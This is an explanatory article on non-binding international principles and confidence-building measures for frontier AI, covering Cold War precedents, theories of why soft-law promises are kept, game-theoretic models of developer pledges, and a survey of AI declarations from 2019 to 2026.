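# Non-binding international principles and confidence-building measures for frontier AI development

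## What non-binding principles and confidence-building measures are

Non-binding international principles are written statements in which governments or companies say how they intend to behave, without making a legal commitment. Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are practical steps that make one party's conduct more predictable to another, so that fear or misreading is less likely to start a crisis. The best-known examples come from the Cold War and include direct lines between capitals, letters announcing military exercises, and invitations to send officers to observe them. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed both principles and CBMs for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. It is unclear whether such measures can change how these models are developed, because private companies do most of the work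 and outsiders seldom check it.

### Making a frontier model

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which start out random. In a *training run*, computers feed the model text, images and code, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjust the weights a little to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months. In later stages the model attempts tasks, and the training software reinforces whatever led to success. The developer can then copy the finished file and run it on far less hardware than it took to produce.

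The arithmetic happens on specialised chips, tens of thousands of them or more, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. Engineers count the work in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them a single sum such as an addition or a multiplication. The total for a run is its *training compute*. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, gets 40% of that speed out of them in practice, and runs them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The training compute is then

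10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before the run begins, which is why people who draft rules favor *compute thresholds*, amounts above which a rule or a promise applies. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can estimate training compute without seeing the model. But training compute doesn't determine how good the model will be, because better algorithms get more ability from the same number of operations.

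Companies own or rent most of this equipment. Frontier AI comes mostly from the private sector, as Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) observe in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, whereas CBMs used to be handled by militaries and defence ministries. A government already knows about its own army's exercises, but it has to learn about a company's training run from the company before it can announce it.

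### From Helsinki to Vienna

*Soft law* is lawyers' term for written norms that aim to guide conduct but create no legal obligation, or only a weak or vague one. It includes most international principles on AI. It also includes *politically binding* commitments, which states promise to keep but which are not treaties and which no court can enforce. The measures that brought the term "confidence-building measure" (CBM) into diplomacy were politically binding.

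Confidence-building measures arose from the fear of surprise attack. Troops gathering for an exercise look much like troops gathering for an invasion until they reach the border, so a neighbour that sees 30,000 soldiers assemble has to guess their purpose. If it guesses war, it mobilises, which frightens the other side. In the *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*, part of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states acknowledged the danger of misreading military activities about which they lacked clear and timely information. They promised one another 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. This is an example of *notification*, which means telling another party about an activity before it starts or after something has gone wrong. Inviting observers was optional. In the Soviet Union, the promise of notice applied only within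 250 kilometres of its European borders, according to the history that accompanies the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986).

The next round of talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984, and for eighteen months the delegations mostly argued about what the talks were for. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted declarations, while NATO wanted concrete measures. A substantive agreement looked possible only in the late summer of 1986, when the Soviet Union showed it was willing to accept on-site inspection. The document the conference adopted that September required 42 days' notice of land exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The host had to invite observers from every participating state to exercises above 17,000 troops. A state that doubted the information it had been given could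 send inspectors, by air or on the ground, and the host had no right to refuse them.

*Observation* means seeing another party's activity, either with its permission or from outside without it, as satellites do. *Verification* is stricter and means establishing whether the other party is doing what it said, using evidence it cannot easily fake. Giving notice of an activity does not by itself achieve either, even when the sender is honest. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, states report on their laboratories and research programmes in standard forms. Puscas's 2024 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, describes these returns as scant and inconsistent, and adds that a state may send in wrong information because it was short of time or its agencies failed to coordinate.

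In Vienna in 1990, the states built the Helsinki and Stockholm measures into a new document that included yearly exchanges of military information, and they have updated it four times since. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) describes it as politically binding on all 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the body that grew out of the Helsinki talks. Russia suspended its participation in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and withdrew for good that March, after invading Ukraine. Legal force would not necessarily have kept Russia in, since it had also suspended the legally binding Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007.

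### Binding or not, informing or restraining

Discussions of CBMs often conflate whether a measure is legally binding with whether it informs a rival or restrains the party that adopts it. The two questions are independent, and examples exist of every combination.

| | Informs | Restrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Legally binding** | Open Skies Treaty (1992): members let one another's observation aircraft fly over their territory | Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972): American and Soviet warships may not harass each other |
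| **Not legally binding** | Vienna Document (1990): states exchange military information every year | Stockholm Document (1986): no exercise above 40,000 troops unless the state announced it a year ahead |

Each example in the table is a single provision, because a whole document can fall into more than one cell. For example, the Stockholm Document also has provisions on sharing information, and the 1999 version of the Vienna Document also limits how many large exercises a state may hold.

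Some confidence-building measures (CBMs) are legally binding. Puscas defines CBMs as voluntary and without legal force, yet counts the Incidents at Sea Agreement among the early examples, and that agreement bound both navies' governments under international law. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, describe CBMs as often voluntary, but their historical examples include the data exchanges required by the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. (The two works share a main title; the second is the proceedings of a workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley.) It therefore seems better to define CBMs by their purpose, which is to make conduct predictable, than by their legal form.

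The columns also overlap. A duty to announce large exercises implies a ban on unannounced ones, so one could call every notification rule a constraint. Puscas avoids this by counting a measure as a constraint only where the drafters worded it as one. By that test, constraints are the rarer kind. States have adopted them less often in multilateral forums than in bilateral or regional ones, and have often tied them to notification, as at Stockholm. The distinction matters for AI because a company's promise to announce its training runs doesn't limit what it trains, and a promise to pause may give others no way to check whether it has paused.

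### What there is to fear from a training run

In AI, the closest equivalent to a hidden army is an undisclosed lead in capabilities. A government may suspect that a rival has trained a much stronger model than any it has shown, and will use it for cyberattacks or weapons research before others can respond. Outsiders have little evidence with which to check this. Shoker and colleagues point out that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. Many developers also keep the original model private and release a version with further safety training, so outsiders who test the public product aren't testing the original. Even if outsiders knew what a model could do, they would learn little about how its owner intended to use it, because hospitals and intelligence agencies can use the same model.

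Giving notice works less well against this fear than it did against the fear of surprise attack. When a state announces a military exercise, it tells its neighbour that the troops are there for a harmless reason. But announcing an enormous training run may confirm what a rival feared, and may well leave it more frightened than before.

Accidents that look like attacks are a more promising case. The workshop's proceedings describe how the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing 290 civilians. The ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. It later corrected itself, but the crew kept to the first reading. The commander of a nearby ship had identified the plane correctly but kept quiet because he trusted the machine more than his own judgement. Aegis was not AI in the present sense, but the episode shows how machine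 error and human error can combine, and how hard it then is for the injured side to tell a mistake from a deliberate attack. In their 2024 article, Shoker and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: a state that has disclosed a weakness in its system beforehand will find it easier to persuade others that an incident was a malfunction than if it first mentions the weakness after the damage.

A false belief can also do harm without any incident. Suppose one government wrongly thinks that a company in a rival country is months away from a decisive model. It presses its own developers to hurry and to test less. The rival sees the hurry, takes it as a sign of hostile intent, and speeds up as well. In this case, accurate information should calm both sides if each believes what the other tells it, since the truth is less alarming than the rumour, but establishing that trust is most of the difficulty.

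### Early lists of measures for AI

The United Nations keeps a repository of military CBMs under five headings: communication and coordination, observation and verification, military constraint, training and education, and cooperation and integration. The OpenAI and Berkeley workshop, which included people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, drew on this list but used four headings. It kept communication, observation and cooperation, added transparency, and dropped constraint and training as separate headings.

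For communication and coordination, the participants proposed crisis hotlines and sharing information about incidents, but they acknowledged weaknesses in both. In February 2023, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. The participants also could not agree on which model behaviours would count as an incident.

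Its main proposal for transparency was the system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of *red teaming* (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of the model). A card lets a developer disclose what a model can do without revealing how it built the model, but readers often cannot check the contents because they lack access to the version the card describes.

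Observation and verification yielded the fewest measures that applied to training. Shoker and colleagues cite the inspection systems of arms control treaties and American export controls on chips, which they think are insufficient to prevent misuse. They then discuss provenance records and watermarks, which show that a text or image came from an AI system. Paraphrasing can remove a watermark from text, and simple image compression can remove some watermarks from pictures. A perfect watermark would help a state judge a suspicious video during a crisis, but it would not reveal what a rival was training.

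The proposals for cooperation were joint red teaming, table-top exercises in which the parties rehearse a crisis, and shared datasets and evaluations. For example, companies could pool examples of dangerous requests that a model should refuse. According to the proceedings, rivals can cooperate in these ways without giving up much competitive advantage, because safety research is to some extent separate from performance research.

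None of the workshop's measures limits what anyone may train. The participants also did not list advance notice of training runs, although advance notice of military exercises had been the central measure at Helsinki. The omission may not be significant, since Shoker and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive. The proceedings date from August 2023, before Britain and the United States had set up their AI safety institutes, and record what people in and around the companies thought feasible at the time.

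In late May 2024, UNIDIR gathered delegates from every UN regional group and asked them to score a different list of ten suggested CBMs from 1 to 4 for both political acceptability and likely impact. The list covered AI in international security, which is broader than military use, but again no suggestion concerned notice of training runs. The most acceptable measure was a public commitment to write a national AI strategy, which scored 3.7 for acceptability and 3.3 for impact. Agreed principles on the riskiest uses of AI, perhaps in a politically binding document, scored 3.6 for impact but only 3.2 for acceptability. Talks between militaries scored well on both. A new UN expert group on CBMs for AI ranked last, with 2.5 for acceptability and 2.7 for impact.

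Puscas warns that these figures reflect only the states that took part. Some of the low scores may have come from fatigue with new forums, which small delegations struggle to staff, and the delegates were more supportive of exchanges between technical experts on AI safety. Still, a government can publish a strategy without giving anything up, and Puscas reads the lower score for agreed principles as possible reluctance to take on a commitment, even one without legal force.

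## Why a promise without legal force might be kept

Governments hesitate to make even non-binding commitments, which suggests that they expect some pressure to keep them. They have sometimes kept such commitments for years. In 1979 President Carter signed SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, but he stopped seeking the Senate's approval after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1982 the Reagan administration told Moscow that it would not seek approval either. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless followed the treaty's rules for several years, each as long as the other did (Guzman and Meyer, 2010, *International Soft Law*). The United States did so even though Reagan was still complaining in May 1982 that the treaty legitimised an arms race (Lipson, 1991, *Why are some international agreements informal?*).

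Theorists of soft law try to explain why governments make promises that no court can enforce, and why they sometimes keep them.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses three scales to describe agreements, instead of sorting them into binding and non-binding as lawyers often do. *Obligation* is the degree to which the law binds the parties. *Precision* is how clearly the rules define what the parties must do. *Delegation* is how much authority the parties have given someone else, such as a court, to interpret the rules and settle disputes.

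An agreement can score high on one scale and low on the others. Abbott and colleagues rate the Helsinki Final Act low on obligation and delegation but high on precision. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is binding and precise but gives outside bodies little authority. The Group of 7, a forum of rich democracies, scores low on all three.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of the scales, because otherwise nobody could test whether more law produces more compliance. They also left out how demanding a rule is, since a non-binding declaration can contain the same rule as a treaty.

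For AI, vague wording may weaken a promise more than a lack of legal force does. Nobody can show that a developer broke a promise to train its models "responsibly", but a single internal document could show that it broke a promise to tell other developers before any training run above 10^26 FLOP.

### Why governments choose not to bind themselves

Large companies may sign a non-binding letter of intent during negotiations, but they seldom leave an important final agreement unenforceable. Guzman and Meyer find it odd that governments routinely leave theirs unenforceable.

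In Lipson's account, a government that signs a treaty stakes its national reputation on keeping its word, which makes the promise more credible. An informal agreement avoids such a visible pledge and the fight over ratification. Governments can conclude it quickly and quietly, and they can change or renounce it more easily later. Lipson thinks governments use this form for important matters too, since the United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis informally. Abbott and colleagues add that softer forms are common where governments disagree about the norm itself or guard their sovereignty closely.

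Guzman and Meyer offer a less obvious explanation, based on who gains when a party is penalized for a breach. When a company breaks a contract, the injured side receives damages, but when a government breaks a treaty, it loses reputation that nobody else gains. Retaliation is worse because it harms both sides. A heavier penalty of either kind therefore deters more breaches but destroys more value when one occurs.

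This can favour soft law, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a breach does 10 units of combined harm to the parties. Under a non-binding text, the chance of a breach is 20%, and a breach adds 2 units of harm through lost reputation and retaliation. Legal force lowers the chance to 15% but raises the added harm to 8 units. The expected loss is then 0.20 × 12 = 2.4 without legal force and 0.15 × 18 = 2.7 with it, so the parties should prefer the non-binding text. If legal force cut the chance of a breach to 10%, the expected loss with it would be 0.10 × 18 = 1.8, and they should prefer the treaty.

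Guzman and Meyer also think that governments keep a rule non-binding when they doubt it will still suit them later. A government can then depart from it more easily and try to lead the others to a better rule. This seems to fit compute thresholds well, because a FLOP count that captures the most dangerous models today may miss them in three years as algorithms improve.

### Four reasons to keep a promise

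Most explanations of why a party keeps a promise it could break without legal penalty rely on one or more of four mechanisms, each of which rests on assumptions that can be wrong.

The simplest explanation is the *focal point*, an option that everyone expects everyone else to choose because it stands out. If each party mainly wants to do what the others do, and several arrangements would serve, a text can single out one of them. Each party then follows the text because it expects the others to, and nobody gains by departing from it. Developers might adopt a common method of counting training compute for this reason. Guzman and Meyer rank this as the least significant of their explanations for soft law, because any way of picking the arrangement would work.

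*Reputation* leads a party to keep its promise if four conditions hold: it wants to make other agreements later, its future partners will judge it by how it kept past promises, they can see whether it kept this one, and the later agreements are worth more to it than the breach. Guzman (2008), in *Reputation and International Law*, lists concern for reputation among the reasons states comply without coercion, but says that scholars had not yet explained in detail how a state gains or loses such a reputation. Brewster, responding to Guzman's work, describes law as the means by which states put up their reputation as collateral. On that view, a non-binding promise puts up less collateral, though not necessarily none. Lipson notes that a government already known for breaking promises risks little by making another. For AI, the condition least likely to hold is that partners can see a breach,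 because training runs happen inside private data centres.

*Domestic supporters* can also hold a government to its word. Once it has signed, people in the country who already wanted the conduct the text describes can quote the text to officials. If being caught in a contradiction harms those officials, breaking the promise is worse for them than never having made it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was openly aspirational and not very precise, yet Abbott and colleagues report that a number of states have since written it into their constitutions. This mechanism works only if supporters can speak up safely. After Helsinki, Soviet dissidents set up a group in Moscow to record breaches of the human rights clauses, and the authorities imprisoned several of them. In an AI company, the equivalent would be employees willing to hold managers to a published policy.

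The fourth mechanism is *learning*. When the parties don't yet know which rule would suit them, a loose agreement gets them to meet, try things and compare results. As they learn more about the problem and about one another, they may accept firmer commitments. For example, the 1985 Vienna Convention on ozone was binding but vague, and the precise Montreal Protocol followed two years later. But a soft agreement doesn't guarantee a harder one. Abbott and colleagues also point to whaling, where the level of legalisation has stayed much the same, and to exchange rates, where governments moved from fixed rates to floating ones and legalisation seems to have declined.

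### When a pledge can change conduct

Whether any of these mechanisms is strong enough depends on what a party gains by breaking its word. A simple game makes this precise. Its two players, A and B, are developers or governments that control developers. Each must decide whether to restrain itself, for example by delaying a training run until it has finished its safety tests, or to race. They choose at the same time, and neither can see the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented, and A's are listed first.

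| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Economists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. If B restrains, A does better by restraining (4) than by racing (3). If B races, A does better by racing (2) than by restraining (0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both *equilibria*, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its choice alone, but both sides prefer mutual restraint.

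Now let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will restrain. A's expected payoffs are:

restrain: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is at least as good as racing for A when 4p ≥ 2 + p, that is, when p ≥ 2/3. Suppose A initially thinks B is equally likely to race or restrain, so p = 1/2. Restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so A races. Then B pledges to restrain, and A, who half believes the pledge, raises p to 3/4. Restraint is now worth 3 and racing 2.75, so A restrains. The pledge changes A's choice even though it has no legal force and leaves the payoffs unchanged.

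If the payoff from racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, while restraint is still worth 4p. Restraint would be at least as good only if p were 2 or more, which is impossible for a probability, so A races even if it is certain that B will choose restraint. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a single round, a pledge from B gives A no reason to choose restraint, even if B is sincere and A believes it.

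### Aumann's objection

Even in the stag hunt, A has a reason to ignore B's pledge. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised it in 1990, and *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) explains and tests it. Suppose B intends to race. B gets 3 if A believes the pledge and restrains itself, but only 2 if A doesn't believe it and races. B therefore gains from being believed even when the pledge is false, and will make the pledge whatever it intends to do, so A learns nothing from it. Economists call such a statement *cheap talk* because the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false.

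The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted the logic but still suspected that talk would work. If B thinks A will believe its pledge, B expects A to restrain itself, and B then does best by restraining itself too, which earns it 4 instead of 3. B has a motive to lie only if it has already decided to race or doubts that A will believe it. Farrell had earlier raised this question of timing. He thought Aumann was right if B chooses its move before its message, but that the case was unclear if the message comes first.

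Charness tested this on 252 people in Barcelona, almost all of them undergraduates. In each of ten rounds he paired them anonymously and had one member of each pair mark on a slip which move they intended to make. Both then chose. He used three sets of payoffs. In the one with the same 2/3 threshold as the stag hunt above, pairs reached the best outcome 84% of the time when one of them could send a message and 21% when neither could. Across all three sets, the figures were 86% and 16%. Talk worked just as well in Aumann's own example, which has a threshold of 7/8.

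In a prisoner's dilemma, promises rarely led to cooperation. Senders promised 79% of the time to cooperate but kept the promise only about one time in ten, and few receivers believed them. Both players cooperated in 2 of 90 pairings. Because people broke written promises here, putting a promise in writing cannot by itself explain why people kept their word in the stag hunt.

Charness then reversed the order, so that senders had to commit to a move before writing the message, and receivers knew this. The frequency of the best outcome fell to 38%. Of the six groups of players, two cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped cooperating, and two were still mixed at the end. In his most cautious statistical test, these results did not differ significantly from those without any message.

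An experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), reported in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, gave Aumann's view more support. In it, both players sent messages instead of one. By Charness's account, they announced cooperation 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Even when both had announced it, a player followed through only half the time. In a similar game where someone who meant to defect had nothing to gain from the other's cooperation, the figure was 96%. Charness repeated the experiment with the same payoffs but let only one player send a message, and again found the best outcome in 84% of pairings. He isn't sure why the results differ. People may find two simultaneous messages harder to interpret, or may trust a written message more than one on a computer.

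Talk can evidently change how people play a stag hunt, but the experiments that most resemble AI development had discouraging results. Rival developers usually make promises to one another, as Clark and colleagues' players did. A developer may also have planned and paid for its next training run before it promises anything, much like a player who chooses a move before writing the message. The students knew each other's payoffs exactly, while developers and governments have to guess.

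### Repeated play and costly signals

Players who meet again can punish a broken promise, which can make restraint worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side restrains until it sees the other race, and then races for good. A side that cheats gains 1 in each round before the other notices (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). Let d be the value a side puts on the next round as a fraction of the present one, and k the number of rounds the other side takes to notice. Keeping the promise is then at least as good as cheating if d^k ≥ 1/3. A side that values each round at 60% of the one before will keep the promise if the other notices within two rounds, since 0.6^2 = 0.36, but will cheat if noticing takes three, since 0.6^3 is about 0.22.

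In theory, observation matters mainly because promises that would otherwise fail can hold if a rival notices violations sooner. SALT II seems to have worked roughly this way, with each side watching the other and complaining. In June 1985 Reagan accused the Soviet Union of testing a missile that the treaty prohibited, and reserved the right to respond in proportion.

More ambitious promises need heavier punishments. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) models two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5% cut, but a cut of about 37% requires the threat of permanent retaliation, and no threat supports a larger one. This is because, as cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement.

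Repetition also helps only if there is a later round in which to punish a broken promise. If one developer could build a model so far ahead that the others could never catch up, the punishment would never come. People who expect such a lead have little reason to trust promises that depend on retaliation.

The other way to get around Aumann's objection is to send a *costly signal*, an act that a party with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. In the stag hunt, a party that has already decided to race gains 1 if the other side believes it (3 instead of 2), while a party that is ready to restrain itself gains 2 (4 instead of 2). If sending the signal lowers the sender's payoff by 1.5, only the party that is ready to restrain itself will send it.

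Requiring a sacrifice to back up a promise doesn't screen out a party with bad intentions if that party has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Being believed is then worth 3 to it (5 instead of 2), so any sacrifice large enough to deter it would also deter an honest party. The promise needs to be backed by an act that makes a liar lose more than an honest party would. Letting outsiders in is the obvious candidate, because they might find a liar's hidden training run.

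Openness can also harm honest developers. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage observes that the information needed to show that a project is harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. He suggests that neutral auditors could vouch for a claim without releasing the evidence, and that rivals could share information gradually as each sees the other reciprocate. He also proposes bounties for whistleblowers anywhere in the world who report false claims. Bounties fit the theory well, because rewarding true reports mostly burdens developers who lie. But Brundage warns that a badly designed scheme could reward people for inventing misconduct or leaking secrets.

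### Which game is AI?

Brundage reasons as though AI were close to a stag hunt. He expects developers and militaries to cut corners on safety largely because they fear that others will take advantage of their caution. If they could see that rivals were being careful, he argues, they could be more careful themselves. But his definition of harmless AI leaves out economic rivalry, so a country could meet it and still threaten to outcompete another. He also grants that a military may want its rivals to fear its systems.

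Scholars have a similar dispute about treaties in general. The group that Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, which includes Abram and Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, thinks that states mostly comply without any threat of punishment. In this group's view, failures to comply usually come from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and the remedy is to talk and help. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most important agreements resemble prisoner's dilemmas, in which somebody always has a reason to cheat. Neither group was writing about AI, but expecting promises about frontier AI to hold without enforcement is close to the managerial view.

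Much of the disagreement is about the payoff from racing alone, T. If the other payoffs stay the same, restraint requires p ≥ 2/(6 − T). The threshold is 2/3 when T is 3 and 4/5 when T is 3.5, and when T is above 4 no value of p is high enough. People who expect the leader to win a lasting military or commercial advantage will put T high. People who worry about accidents will put it lower, because an accident can ruin the winner as well. If winning alone is worth 5, but a developer that skips its tests risks a disaster that leaves it with nothing, then a 10% chance of disaster makes racing alone worth 4.5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A 40% chance makes it worth 3, which gives the stag hunt above. Two governments that agree on the value of winning could therefore disagree about which game they are in, because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

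They may also be wrong about each other's payoffs. Suppose that A has stag hunt payoffs but thinks there is a 40% chance that B has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, which would lead B to race whatever it had promised. Even if A is sure that B would otherwise keep its pledge, A can't put the probability of restraint above 60%, which is below the 2/3 it needs. So A races, and B may be reasoning in the same way about A. Talks about AI safety research could help even if nobody promises anything, provided that they give each side real evidence of how the other sees the danger.

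Restraint is also harder to sustain among more developers. Suppose there are five, and one racing would spoil restraint for the rest. If each of the other four independently has a 90% chance of restraining, the chance that all four do so is 0.9^4, or about 66%, which is just too low for the fifth to restrain. Charness cites earlier experiments in which small fixed groups reached the best outcome and large groups did not.

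The incentives to keep a promise probably differ by activity. A developer that warns others about a flaw in a widely used safety method gives up little and gains if they do the same, but one that stops training while its rivals continue may lose its place in the market. A good record of sharing warnings would therefore be weak evidence that developers would keep a promise to pause training.

### The selection problem

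Even if researchers find that parties keep nearly all of their non-binding promises, this might mean very little, because the parties may have promised only what was easy to do. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The players make about equally few mistakes in both, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She hasn't considered that the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

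Governments choose which promises to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean that states keep their promises without enforcement, or that they only promise what needs no enforcement. To tell these apart, Downs and colleagues look at an agreement's *depth*, the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

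SALT II looks much less impressive when judged by depth. It required both sides to reduce their launchers and bombers, but it allowed the number of long-range missiles with several warheads to rise by 40% and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. Its limits closely matched what both governments already planned to build. Downs and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mostly formalized cuts that polluters were ready to make voluntarily. By contrast, they call the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s the most ambitious arms control agreement ever written, and it had the most compliance problems. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were well over the limit.

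Some cases seem to contradict this view. The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race made deep arms cuts without provisions for enforcement. The strategic arms reduction agreement, for instance, cut nuclear warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so nobody can say what it would have built without the treaties. That may be right, but one could dismiss almost any counterexample on the same grounds. Enforcement may also do harm. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite studies of private contracts which suggest that the threat of sanctions may reduce people's willingness to keep agreements voluntarily.

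Even so, the selection problem makes compliance alone poor evidence that a promise works. *Compliance* is conduct that matches the promise, and *effect* is the part of that conduct that would not have happened without it. A promise with higher compliance can have a smaller effect. Suppose ten developers promise to publish a safety report for every new model, and nine do so, but eight of them would have done it anyway. Compliance is 90%, but the promise has changed the conduct of only one developer. Suppose the same ten promise to let outsiders test their models before release, and only four do so, none of whom would have otherwise. Compliance is 40%, but the promise has changed the conduct of four. If the aim is to change how companies build frontier AI, the second result is better.

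Effect is harder to measure, because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the promise. Downs and colleagues suggest basing that estimate on conditions when the parties signed, or extending the trend from the years before. One can also compare parties that signed with similar ones that did not, although those that signed may already have intended to comply. All of these estimates are rough, especially in AI, where companies change their practices from one model to the next and a trend from two years ago may be a poor guide. Dates are often the best evidence available. If a developer adopted a practice before it made the promise, the promise didn't cause the adoption, though it may have discouraged the developer from dropping the practice later.

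## International principles on frontier AI and what became of them in law

Since 2019 governments have adopted several sets of common principles on AI. None is legally binding, and all rate low on obligation on Abbott and colleagues' scales. They differ in how precisely they specify what a frontier developer should do, and in whether anyone follows up.

| Text | Adopted by | Request to frontier developers | Precision | Follow-up |
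|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | 47 governments and the EU together | Keep systems secure and safe, and able to be overridden | Low | The OECD tracks national policies, not developers |
| Hiroshima code of conduct (October 2023) | G7 | Eleven actions, including testing, security and incident reporting | Medium: names the dangers, sets no limits | Companies may answer a public OECD questionnaire |
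| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Test for safety; be open about plans for handling dangerous capabilities | Low | Later summits and an international scientific report |
| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU. China joined neither | Manage severe risks, with thresholds to follow | Low | A network of government AI safety institutes |
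| Paris statement (February 2025) | About 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain | Nothing specific | Very low | None for developers |
| UN resolution on the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue (August 2025) | UN General Assembly, without a vote | None | High, but only about the two bodies | Yearly reports and meetings |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | Close to 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Nothing specific | Very low | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools |
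| Carolina Principles (September 2026) | G20 ministers | None; governments should limit new regulation | Low | Leaders' summit in Miami, December 2026 |

### What governments have asked of developers

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the earliest of these texts in May 2019. Its governments agreed that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives. A developer could claim to meet that standard with almost any amount of testing. In 2024 the governments added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

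The G7's Hiroshima code is far more detailed. Under the code, a developer should test its models before and after release, using its own staff and independent testers. It should look for dangers such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It should also secure its model weights, publish what its models can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. But the G7 did not specify what test result would be bad enough to withhold a model.

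Developers had no common way to report on any of this for fifteen months, until the OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025. The framework is a seven-part questionnaire on matters such as how a developer identifies risks and secures its systems. About twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer did. The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them, and because they are free text, two companies can describe very different amounts of testing in similar words. A developer that already publishes system cards can fill in much of the questionnaire from them. A full set of reports would therefore show that developers complied with the framework, but would be only weak evidence that it changed what they do.

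The Bletchley Declaration matters mostly for who signed it, including China. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) treats China's signature as one sign of Beijing's willingness to cooperate, and quotes the declaration's statement that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". The memo is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. The signatories gave frontier developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but let them decide what that meant.

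Six months later, at Seoul, ministers came closer to making a testable commitment. They agreed to work out thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe unless the developer reduced them, and aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. That summit ended without any agreed thresholds. A group of companies had also made a related pledge at Seoul, which was more demanding in some respects.

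The Paris statement deals mainly with access to AI, jobs and energy use. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against paralysing the technology with regulation (Stan, 2026, *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). The British government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Its passages on safety rely on voluntary measures by industry, so a government worried about burdening developers had little reason to refuse. Support widened as the requests to developers shrank, as one would expect from Downs and colleagues' idea of depth.

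The United Nations has instead set up institutions without first agreeing on rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) lists the resolution that founded the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue among several General Assembly steps on AI, most of which concern development and capacity-building. The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise research without prescribing policy. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can require developers to provide information. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

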